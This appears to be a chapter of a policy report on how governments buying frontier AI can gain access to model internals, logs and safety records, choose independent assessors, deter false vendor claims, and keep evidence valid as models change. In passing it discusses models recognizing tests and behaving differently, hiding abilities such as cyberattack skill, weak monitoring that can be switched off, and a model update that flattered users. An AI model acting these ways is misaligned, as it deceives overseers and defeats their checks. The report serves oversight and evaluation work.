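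A buyer has the most power to negotiate access to a supplier's code and test records before it signs, while another company could still win the contract. Suppose providing that access would cost each of three bidders £2 million. A bidder that charges £10 million for it could lose to one that charges £3 million. After delivery, only the chosen supplier has the records. If the buyer's best alternative is to replace the software for £50 million, the supplier can charge almost that much for access.

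Some evidence also becomes harder to produce over time. Engineers can most easily record why they made a design choice when they make it, and years later they may have left the company. A right to inspect records is therefore of little use unless the contract also requires the supplier to create and keep them.

American weapon programs have similar trouble with technical data rights, the buyer's rights to see and use designs, code, documentation and test records. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined five programs: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. Military Times (2025) reported that all five lacked the rights they needed for depot-level maintenance (overhauls and other heavy repairs). They depended on single suppliers, which officials said could raise costs and lengthen repairs.

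GAO recommended in 2014 that the F-35 program plan for the intellectual property it needed, but the program did not release its plan until July 2025. As of March 2025, DOD did not own an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts, according to The Maritime Executive. A later effort to improve the fighter's maintenance still left critical technical data with the contractors, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*.

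DOD's rights to a design generally depend on who paid to develop it. It gets unlimited rights if the development was funded entirely with government money, but narrower rights if it was funded privately. Under the same principle, a government would have little claim to the inner workings of a frontier AI model, because developers build these models mainly for other customers and with private money, so the buyer has to negotiate for whatever access it needs.

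Buyers can also ask for too much data. GAO warned that excessive demands can raise a program's costs or deter companies from bidding. The five programs had received thousands of documents and other data products, and their staff struggled to check whether these were complete and accurate. GAO chose the programs because they had known data problems, and it studied maintenance rather than safety. But engineers often need the same designs and code to judge a system's safety as they do to repair it.

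### Five kinds of access to a model

A public employment agency in Barcelona had a similar problem with software that searches for job candidates. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analyzed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from five years of the agency's records. For mid-salary jobs, women reached the shortlist at 79 percent of the rate of the most successful group, just below the 80 percent that American auditors often use as a warning threshold.

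The software company did not show the agency or the auditors how its product matched candidates to jobs, or any fairness tests it had run. The agency also had no record of which candidates each search had left out or why its staff had chosen particular search terms. The auditors could therefore establish that women were at a disadvantage, but not how much of this came from the software. Better access to the company's information and better agency records would both have helped.

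For a frontier AI model, a buyer can ask for five kinds of access.

| Access | What the buyer can check | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the system fails on the buyer's questions | That the supplier has not changed the system since the test |
| Queries with logs and fewer safeguards | How well the model and each filter work separately | That the logs are complete |
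| Internal reasoning and activations | Whether the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them | That the reasoning and measurements reflect what drives its behavior |
| Weights | Which version it is testing, and whether more training reveals hidden abilities | The supplier's account of how it trained the model |
| Training and safety records | Which tests the supplier ran, which ones failed and how it monitors the model | That the records are honest and complete |

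Suppose testers ask the benefits agent from the previous section for strangers' records 100 times, and it never discloses one. The model may have refused every time, or it may have produced 40 records that a filter blocked. The testers cannot tell which happened from queries alone. In the second case, an attacker who finds a wording that the filter misses could obtain many records.

Logs can show which database records the agent opened and when a filter activated. If the supplier also lets testers switch off the filter, the testers can measure how often the model attempts a disclosure and then test the filter separately. In the earlier example, testing the two separately cut the number of trials from about 300,000 to 3,300, so a supplier that refuses this access makes the buyer's testing much more expensive.

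Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read this text may find a remark that the task looks like a test. Even without such a remark, the model's activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request, can provide evidence that it recognized the test. Researchers can look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model recognizes a test, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, its good results depended partly on recognizing the test. If nothing changes, the researchers may have found the wrong pattern.

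An agency with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own computers, so the supplier never sees the test questions. It can also compute a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. If the supplier hosts the service, the agency would still need evidence that the supplier is running the same file.

Access to the weights also lets testers train the model further. If a model hides its ability to carry out cyberattacks, training it on examples of successful attacks may reveal it. But these tests need expensive computers and specialists, and failing to find a hidden ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

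Training and safety records can show things that even a copy of the weights cannot, such as whether the supplier ran ten tests and published only the best three. They can also show whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data. They reveal little about how the model will handle a particular agency's work, so the agency still has to run its own tests. Galdón-Clavell cites Casper and colleagues (2024), who argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit, which also needs access to the model's internals and to information about its development and use.

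The benefits agency would probably get the most useful evidence, at the least risk to the supplier, from logs, tests without the filter and the supplier's safety records. Access to the weights makes more sense when a model could help cause severe harm and the agency has people who know how to study it.

### How withheld examples changed an assessment

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but withholds some passages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and assesses the internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's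 safeguards or training.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover all of its AI agents' work and that there were simple ways to switch it off. It described the specific weaknesses only in the private version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This was sensible, since a person or a future model could use the details to avoid detection, but it left readers of the public version unable to tell how serious the gaps were.

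An official with only the public report could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk in July, but would have trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake becomes more dangerous as models improve, because the reviewers were reassured mainly by the models' limited abilities.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied on the internal report alone, so they did not check Anthropic's account against its systems. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and its feedback did not change the conclusions.

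METR had much more access for two assessments it published on November 5 about how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It saw the private risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

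Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore had to take more of the assessment on trust. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence it couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

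### Why suppliers object, and ways around it

Trade secrets are a serious concern because details of how a company trains its models could save a rival months of work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and adds that other details could help malicious actors. An official who reads such material might later join a competitor.

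A supplier can reduce the risk of exposing confidential material by letting an assessor see it and publish only conclusions. The buyer can also require the assessor to state whether anything withheld from the published version affected those conclusions. After a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The buyer can then learn whether a published report omits anything important without seeing the confidential material.

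The danger of theft is greatest for the weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, and an agency may protect its computers less well than the developer does. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to send the weights to every agency that buys a subscription, but the risk of theft is a poor reason to withhold safety test results or the logs of an agency's own conversations.

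Governments also have secrets to protect. GSA's clause for language models uses the term "Government Usage Context" for records of use that reveal how the government works or hint at its nonpublic plans. Logs of an intelligence agency's questions would fit that description even if the answers contained nothing secret. An inspection may therefore require the vendor and the government to show an assessor material they would not show each other.

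Inspection on the supplier's premises lets assessors study the weights without taking a copy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment with access to internal tools, and workspace in its offices. But a supplier that controls the computers may be able to see the test questions, and visitors may not know which records to ask for. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Assessors should therefore record their methods in enough detail for another team to repeat the tests on a later visit.

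Interviews can help assessors find what the documents leave out. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and spoke to staff (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For another review in March 2026, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's own internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the risk report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A contract that provides only for documents would not let assessors ask what they mean.

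In escrow, a neutral party holds material and releases it to the buyer under agreed conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or refusal to cooperate after an accident. This works well for test records and a filter's code, provided someone checks that the deposit is complete. Putting the model's weights in escrow creates another copy that could be stolen. The supplier could instead deposit only a fingerprint of the weights, which investigators could later use to check whether a model was the one the buyer had tested. Escrow does not help a buyer decide whether to accept the system, because the buyer cannot inspect the material until it is released.

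Assessors with security clearances can examine a supplier's secrets alongside classified logs and report their conclusion to both the supplier and the buyer. The next section covers who these assessors are and who pays them.

Tiered access keeps the buyer's demands proportionate to the possible harm. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters may need only queries and logs. The benefits agency would add the supplier's safety records and tests without the filter. An agency that wants a model to help choose military targets could also require the supplier to let security-cleared assessors study the weights on its premises. This approach follows GAO's warning about demanding too much data, but the agency has to choose the tier by use, because the same model may draft letters in one office and help choose targets in another.

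### What current contracts grant

OMB's purchasing rules require suppliers to provide the access an independent evaluation needs, but each agency must negotiate how much access that is. GSA's clause gives agencies the right to run automated assessments of a model, which they can do with queries alone. Contractors must also provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance with the clause depends on how they have set up the model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency that wants to test a model without filters or see records of failed tests should request this explicitly, because a supplier could reasonably argue that "documentation" means a user manual.

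The clause also requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours. That helps if a supplier misuses government data, but the clause mainly protects data, so a model can give dangerous advice without violating it. The European Commission's model clauses for high-risk AI require technical documents and logs, so a public body that uses these clauses starts with somewhat better access.

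A buyer that chooses an open-weight model can download the weights without negotiating for them. A fully open model, as GSA defines it, also comes with its training code and data. Either choice makes inspection much easier, but the agency may have to accept a less capable model and do more of the running and monitoring itself. Open weights do not guarantee access to the developer's internal reports on tests and incidents.

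The deepest access described here came from agreements between a developer and an outside evaluator. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An agency that buys Anthropic's models can read what METR publishes, but METR's arrangement gives the agency no right to see the evidence behind it.

The benefits agency could write such a right into its request for proposals. Bidders would have to quote a price for keeping logs for two years, allowing tests with the filter off, and allowing inspection on their premises of all safety test results, including failures. They would also have to let the assessor say whether any withheld evidence mattered. A bidder could refuse some of these terms, but the agency would find out while it could still choose another supplier.

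## Who checks the supplier's claims, and what a false claim costs

Even if the benefits agency wins every access right it asks for, it will learn nothing unless somebody reads the records, runs the tests and reports the results. The cheapest option is self-attestation, in which the supplier signs a statement that it meets a requirement. A buyer that wants more can ask for a report from a third-party assessor, a body that is neither buyer nor supplier. The report's value depends a good deal on who picks and pays the assessor.

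### Cybersecurity in the defense industry

Since the end of 2017 DOD has expected companies that hold its sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, such as making employees prove their identity in two ways when they log in. At first it relied on the companies' own statements that they complied. DOD's inspector general examined nine contractors in 2019 and found that they had not applied the requirements consistently. Some allowed weak passwords, and some had left known vulnerabilities unrepaired. DOD's contracting offices had no process for checking a company's networks before awarding a contract. The auditors did not pick the nine companies to be representative, so the audit does not show how common the gaps were.

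DOD then told companies to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and file the result. According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP left the old score on file until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena.

The Pentagon's remedy is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and began writing into new contracts on November 10, 2025. Companies that hold only basic contract information still assess themselves every year. Most of those with more sensitive information need an outside assessor to check all 110 requirements every three years. Government assessors examine the few companies with the most sensitive work. A senior official at each company must affirm every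 year that it still complies.

For the first year, DOD asked mainly for self-assessments. Under its rule, outside certification would become a normal condition on November 10, 2026, for contracts that need it, and the program would be in full use in November 2028. Tillipman recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) how industry opposition had narrowed the program and slowed it for years. If DOD keeps to the schedule, the full remedy will arrive nine years after the inspector general's audit.

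A company chooses and pays its own CMMC assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. To limit this leniency, DOD requires assessors to be accredited by an official body and bars them from certifying companies they helped to prepare. It can also send its own staff to repeat an assessment and override the certificate. It is too early to know whether certified companies lose less information.

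Even a perfect certificate covers only the developer's own networks. The benefits agency could learn from it that the developer looks after government files, but not whether the developer's agent gives one claimant's details to another.

### What vendors disclose when nobody checks

Local governments often buy AI with even less information. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions about a product's design, data, testing and governance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two reviewers independently scored each one from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten public officials.

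Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some reported results were hard to interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, which would have let a buyer compare products.

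The interviews help explain this. Several vendors treated the FactSheet as advertising because the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable registry. They also worried that competitors would use public records laws to get their answers. Others had built their products on a model such as GPT-4 and did not know how its developer had trained it. The coalition mainly checked whether a FactSheet was complete.

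Kuehnert and colleagues measured how much vendors disclosed but did not check whether it was true, so the study is not evidence that vendors lied. The FactSheets were also voluntary, and vendors might reveal more in a confidential document required by contract. A frontier developer would know far more about its own model than these vendors did, and those interviewed had at most 200 employees each. Still, the results support the recommendation that governments use FactSheets to start a conversation and judge quality by tests or independent audits.

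A vague answer also carries almost no legal risk for the vendor, because nobody can prove that a claim like "high accuracy" was false.

### When a false claim pays

For a supplier that cares only about money, a false claim pays whenever q × F is less than S, where S is the money saved by skipping the work, F is the cost of being caught, and q is the chance of being caught.

Suppose a supplier skips safety tests that would have cost $1 million, claims to have run them, and would lose $10 million if the government proved the claim false. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, its expected loss is $500,000, which is less than the cost of the tests. Running the tests is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds 10 percent.

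| Total cost of being caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $1 million saving |
|---|---|
| $2 million | More than 50% |
| $3 million | More than 33% |
| $10 million | More than 10% |
| $50 million | More than 2% |

To catch a supplier making a false claim, someone has to inspect its work, the inspection has to reveal the problem, and lawyers have to prove that the company knew. If the chances of these are 50, 60 and 30 percent, the overall chance is 9 percent. A $10 million penalty then has an expected value of $900,000, which is just short of what is needed to deter the false claim. A precise claim makes proof easier, because investigators can check whether a supplier that reported 30,000 test conversations has the records.

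Larger penalties can make up for weak detection only to a point. If a developer saves $1 million by skipping tests and has a 1 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter it, but a company worth $20 million cannot lose more than $20 million. Skipping tests can also save a developer much more than the tests cost. If testing would delay a launch by a month and cost the developer $100 million in sales, a $10 million penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain.

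Most companies probably do not calculate this coldly, and they may worry more about losing future contracts than about any fine. But a buyer can estimate all three quantities before signing, and should be uneasy if the estimates suggest that the supplier would profit from lying.

### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act of 1863 is the main American law that penalizes lying to obtain federal money. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement that is material to one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to look at its own test results. A company that loses in court pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 (as of 2025) for each false claim.

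The law also raises the chance that a supplier who makes a false claim is caught. A private person with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. At an AI developer, that person might be an engineer who saw which tests failed.

Whistleblowers started three recent cybersecurity cases. MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower, its former head of security, received $851,000. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, agreed to pay $8.4 million over an internal computer system that allegedly fell short of DOD's requirements. That July, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over the government's allegation that it had sold agencies DNA-sequencing machines with vulnerable software while claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. The Justice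 Department considered such claims false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines.

Illumina's case is the closest to AI because it concerned the safety of a product. But the company settled, so no court ruled on the government's theory. Settlements also weaken the deterrent, since companies that settle usually pay closer to twice the government's loss than three times. If that loss equals what the supplier saved, a penalty of twice the loss deters a false claim only when the chance of being caught exceeds 50 percent.

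The act is the weakest deterrent when AI is sold at a very low price. If damages were three times the price, a developer that charged $1 for a subscription would owe $3. Even with the extra penalty for each claim, the developer would risk little unless a court counted the harm the model caused as part of the government's damages.

Prosecutors must also show that the false statement was material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that labeling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. If officials know that a supplier has broken a requirement and pay anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that discovers its chatbot has failed a test, says nothing and renews the subscription may therefore lose its strongest legal claim against the supplier.

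### An AI clause with payment attached

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to the department's contracting officers, contains a contract clause meant to establish materiality in advance. The clause is for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. It requires contractors to follow the administration's two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to document what their systems can and cannot do. Part (e) makes both duties material and makes compliance a condition of the government's obligation to accept and pay for the work.

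If a contractor doesn't meet the clause's requirements, the department can set a deadline for fixing the problem. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the company's performance history or end the contract. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level. Tillipman points out that a main contractor can be liable under the False Claims Act if a failure further down its AI supply chain makes its own certification false, which gives the contractor a reason to demand better evidence from the developer.

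The principles themselves would be hard to enforce. The contractor warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, and a company with a poor model could probably show that it had a process. The duty to document known limitations and failure modes is more useful for safety. If internal emails showed that a company knew its agent leaked records, and its documentation omitted this, the government would have a specific falsehood to prove.

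The contractor still does much of the checking. It runs the bias tests, confirms every year that the system complies and gives the department a summary on request. The department can also ask what adversarial testing the contractor did before deployment. The letter exempts national security systems and, for now, the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's laboratories.

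### The Gujarat experiment

Hiring an assessor makes a false claim more likely to be caught only if the assessor reports what it finds. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private environmental auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurement. A separate team of engineers repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants. In the second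 year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59 percent, so at least 52 percent of plants had exceeded the limit but were reported as compliant. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

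This is strong evidence because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. It cannot show how much each change contributed, since they introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. The old system was also unusually corrupt, and an AI evaluator with an international reputation has more to lose than an auditor little known outside Gujarat.

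The deterrence condition also applies to assessors. Suppose an assessor earns $200,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep its business for five years. An honest but unfavorable report then puts $1 million at risk. If losing its accreditation would cost the assessor $10 million, a lenient report is more profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds 10 percent. Assigning assessors at random removes most of the $1 million incentive, because the developer cannot reward the assessor with more work. Repeat tests raise the chance of exposure.

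A pollution measurement is easier to repeat than a test of an AI model's behavior. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but two teams that attack the same model may find different weaknesses even if both report honestly. Repeat tests for AI would work best where the first team kept an exact record of details such as the questions it asked, the version of the model it tested and how it scored the answers.

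### Nobody read the safety case

An assessor paid by the buyer can fail too. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. The fire probably started when leaking or overflowing fuel reached a hot air pipe. The design had contained this danger for decades, and a safety case commissioned by the Ministry of Defence should have exposed it.

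*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems prepared most of it between 2001 and 2005. When BAE presented the work as finished, it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified, and it did not tell the ministry how many remained. The ministry's project team had given the job to a fairly junior official and signed off the work without adequate scrutiny.

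The project team had also hired QinetiQ, a defense technology company, as an independent adviser. QinetiQ did not read BAE's reports, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry was to accept them. BAE was not paying QinetiQ for this work, so QinetiQ had no need to please it. But the project team wanted the project closed, and everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe.

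The ministry could have caught the problem by asking how many hazards were still open. A contract for AI can make the buyer ask this question by requiring the assessor to list every claim it examined, the evidence it read and the claims it could not confirm, and by barring acceptance until a named official has taken responsibility for each open item.

### Who tests frontier models for the US government

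The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing the US government has to its own assessor of frontier AI. It is an office of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and began as the AI Safety Institute. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

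OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the office that is now CAISI test their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, when CAISI said it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. In March 2026, CAISI also agreed to support testing for GSA's USAi platform, so its work can help the agencies that buy models.

CAISI develops tests with outside partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale AI wrote it with CAISI and tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.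 An agency could use such a test to check a supplier's claim that its model handles dangerous requests carefully. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so a competitor could fairly ask that someone else repeat the comparison.

Tillipman writes that CAISI lacks the resources and the legal backing it needs. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has legal authority to approve test plans and report to Congress, but CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

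On June 2, 2026, President Trump moved one important decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. He did so by signing Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold, in consultation with NIST.

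Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is likely to be covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but buyers could still turn voluntary tests into conditions of sale, as a later section discusses.

The White House said that its AI framework had met the August 1 deadline, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

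CAISI's work also became less visible. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, though testing continued. NIST has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, so publication did not stop entirely.

The NSA's decision would be of limited use to most buyers even if they could see it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, explains that the tests measure a model's offensive cyber abilities. A covered model is one that could do serious damage in a cyberattack, so the label doesn't certify that a model is safe. The benefits agency could not use it to learn whether an agent protects claimants' records.

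### Secret questions and secret standards

Keeping test questions secret is as easy to defend here as in GSA's clause for language models. A Scale official told FedScoop that no model had seen DualChem's questions. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST has a platform for grading models on exclusive data. Tillipman also thinks prompts and attack methods should stay private.

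Keeping the standard secret needs a separate justification. The NSA has a plausible one, because a published threshold might reveal to adversaries which hacking skills worry the agency most, and perhaps which ones it cannot yet defend against. A developer that knew the threshold could also keep a model's score just below it.

The Gujarat auditors did something like that with their readings, but the limit was public, so researchers could also see readings bunched just below it, check them, and expose the auditors. Outsiders cannot look for the same pattern around a secret threshold, or tell whether the NSA applies it evenly to a favored supplier and to a company in dispute with the government.

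Secrecy also affects who can compete, because a large developer that has read the rules can prepare for them while a smaller one has to guess what they are. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

The order lets the government share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but gives no company a right to see its own. A developer could lose business over a mistake it had no chance to correct. The government could avoid much of this risk by publishing which abilities it measures, how it scores them and how a developer can challenge a result, while keeping the questions and the sensitive part of the threshold classified. NIST is already taking public comments on a related problem, with draft guidance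 for measuring how much help a model gives its users open for comment until February 22, 2027.

### Research centers or private auditors

The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit organizations that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

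This would deal with the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed, but it would cause some delay and would not make the assessors independent of the buyer. DOD pays these centers, wants the models and includes the NSA. In 2025, DOD halted the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for DOT&E. To be independent, a research center would need funding that DOD could not cut off after an unwelcome report, and the right to send that report to Congress.

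Tillipman prefers to make CAISI responsible for the public standards and have accredited private assessors do much of the testing. The NSA would contribute classified threat information in a confidential annex. Several assessors could examine more models than one office could, and no single body would need access to every unreleased model. But if developers chose and paid the assessors, the arrangement would resemble CMMC, with requirements that are much harder to check.

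In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment that includes independent audits and a board committee to review each company's controls, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no means of enforcing the commitment. Audits that developers invite can still be informative, as METR's reviews of Anthropic show, but a developer can invite a different auditor next time.

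Accreditation would be more convincing with the safeguards used in Gujarat. Each developer could pay into a fund run by NIST, and NIST would choose a qualified assessor by lot and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The main obstacle is that there may be too few qualified teams. If only three can study a frontier model's internal workings, and one of them has just advised the developer, NIST would have only two to choose from.

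An agency can act without waiting for a national system. The benefits agency could name several acceptable assessors in its request for proposals, pick one at random after choosing the winning supplier, and pay the fee itself. If the assessment costs $300,000, the agency could set aside another $30,000 for a different team to repeat a tenth of the work, which would give the first team reason to expect that someone will check its work.

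## Keeping safety evidence valid when the model changes

An assessor's report describes only the version tested. If version 3.1 of the benefits agent passes its 30,000 test conversations and the supplier switches to version 3.2 a month later, the report describes a version the agency no longer uses.

How much of the report still applies depends on what the supplier changed. When engineers alter a radar's software, they can usually work out which functions share the altered code and repeat those tests. Nobody can do this reliably for a model's weights, because the same weights help produce many different answers. Training meant to make the agent friendlier might also make it more likely to discuss a record with a friendly stranger. Developers often build a new version with similar data and methods, so the old results are still some evidence about it, but they no longer support a limit of 1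 disclosure in 10,000 conversations.

### What can change while the buyer does nothing

| Part of the service | Example of a change | Evidence it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier trains the model further or replaces it | All tests of how the agent behaves |
| System instructions, the standing text a model receives with each request | The supplier tells the agent to be more helpful to relatives | Tests of behavior, especially with relatives |
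| Safety filters | The supplier loosens a filter that blocks too many harmless replies | Tests of what the filter catches |
| Connected tools | A database search starts to return whole files | Tests of what the agent can reach |
| Routing between models | More questions go to a cheaper model | The overall failure rate |

Changing how a service routes conversations between models can invalidate a safety claim, even if the models themselves stay the same. Suppose a service uses a small model that discloses a record in 1 of 5,000 conversations and a large model that discloses one in 50,000. If the small model handles 10 percent of conversations, the overall rate is about 1 in 26,000, well within the agency's limit. If the supplier saves money by sending 90 percent of conversations to the small model, the rate rises to about 1 in 5,500, which exceeds the limit.

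The companies' own accounts of three incidents in 2025 show how such changes can go wrong. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company said the results of its automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery.

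In July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. The company blamed a software update that restored old instructions for about 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. In August, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. The error affected less than 1 percent of the model's requests at first. After a routine change to how the company spread work among its servers, it affected 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic acknowledged that its usual tests had missed the loss of quality users were reporting.

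A buyer who checked only the model's name would not have noticed any of these changes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also missed the problem at first, so a supplier acting in good faith may have nothing to report when it makes a harmful change.

### Notice after the change or approval before it

GSA's clause for language models requires a contractor to tell the government about any material change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes the model's output less accurate or useful. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the contractor has seven calendar days from identifying the change to give notice, so notice can come after the change has reached users. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

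The delay can lead to many more disclosures. The benefits agent handles about 1,370 conversations a day. Suppose an update raises its disclosure rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the supplier takes two weeks to notice and reports the change a week later, within its deadline. By then the agent will have disclosed about 29 people's details, where the old version would have disclosed one or two.

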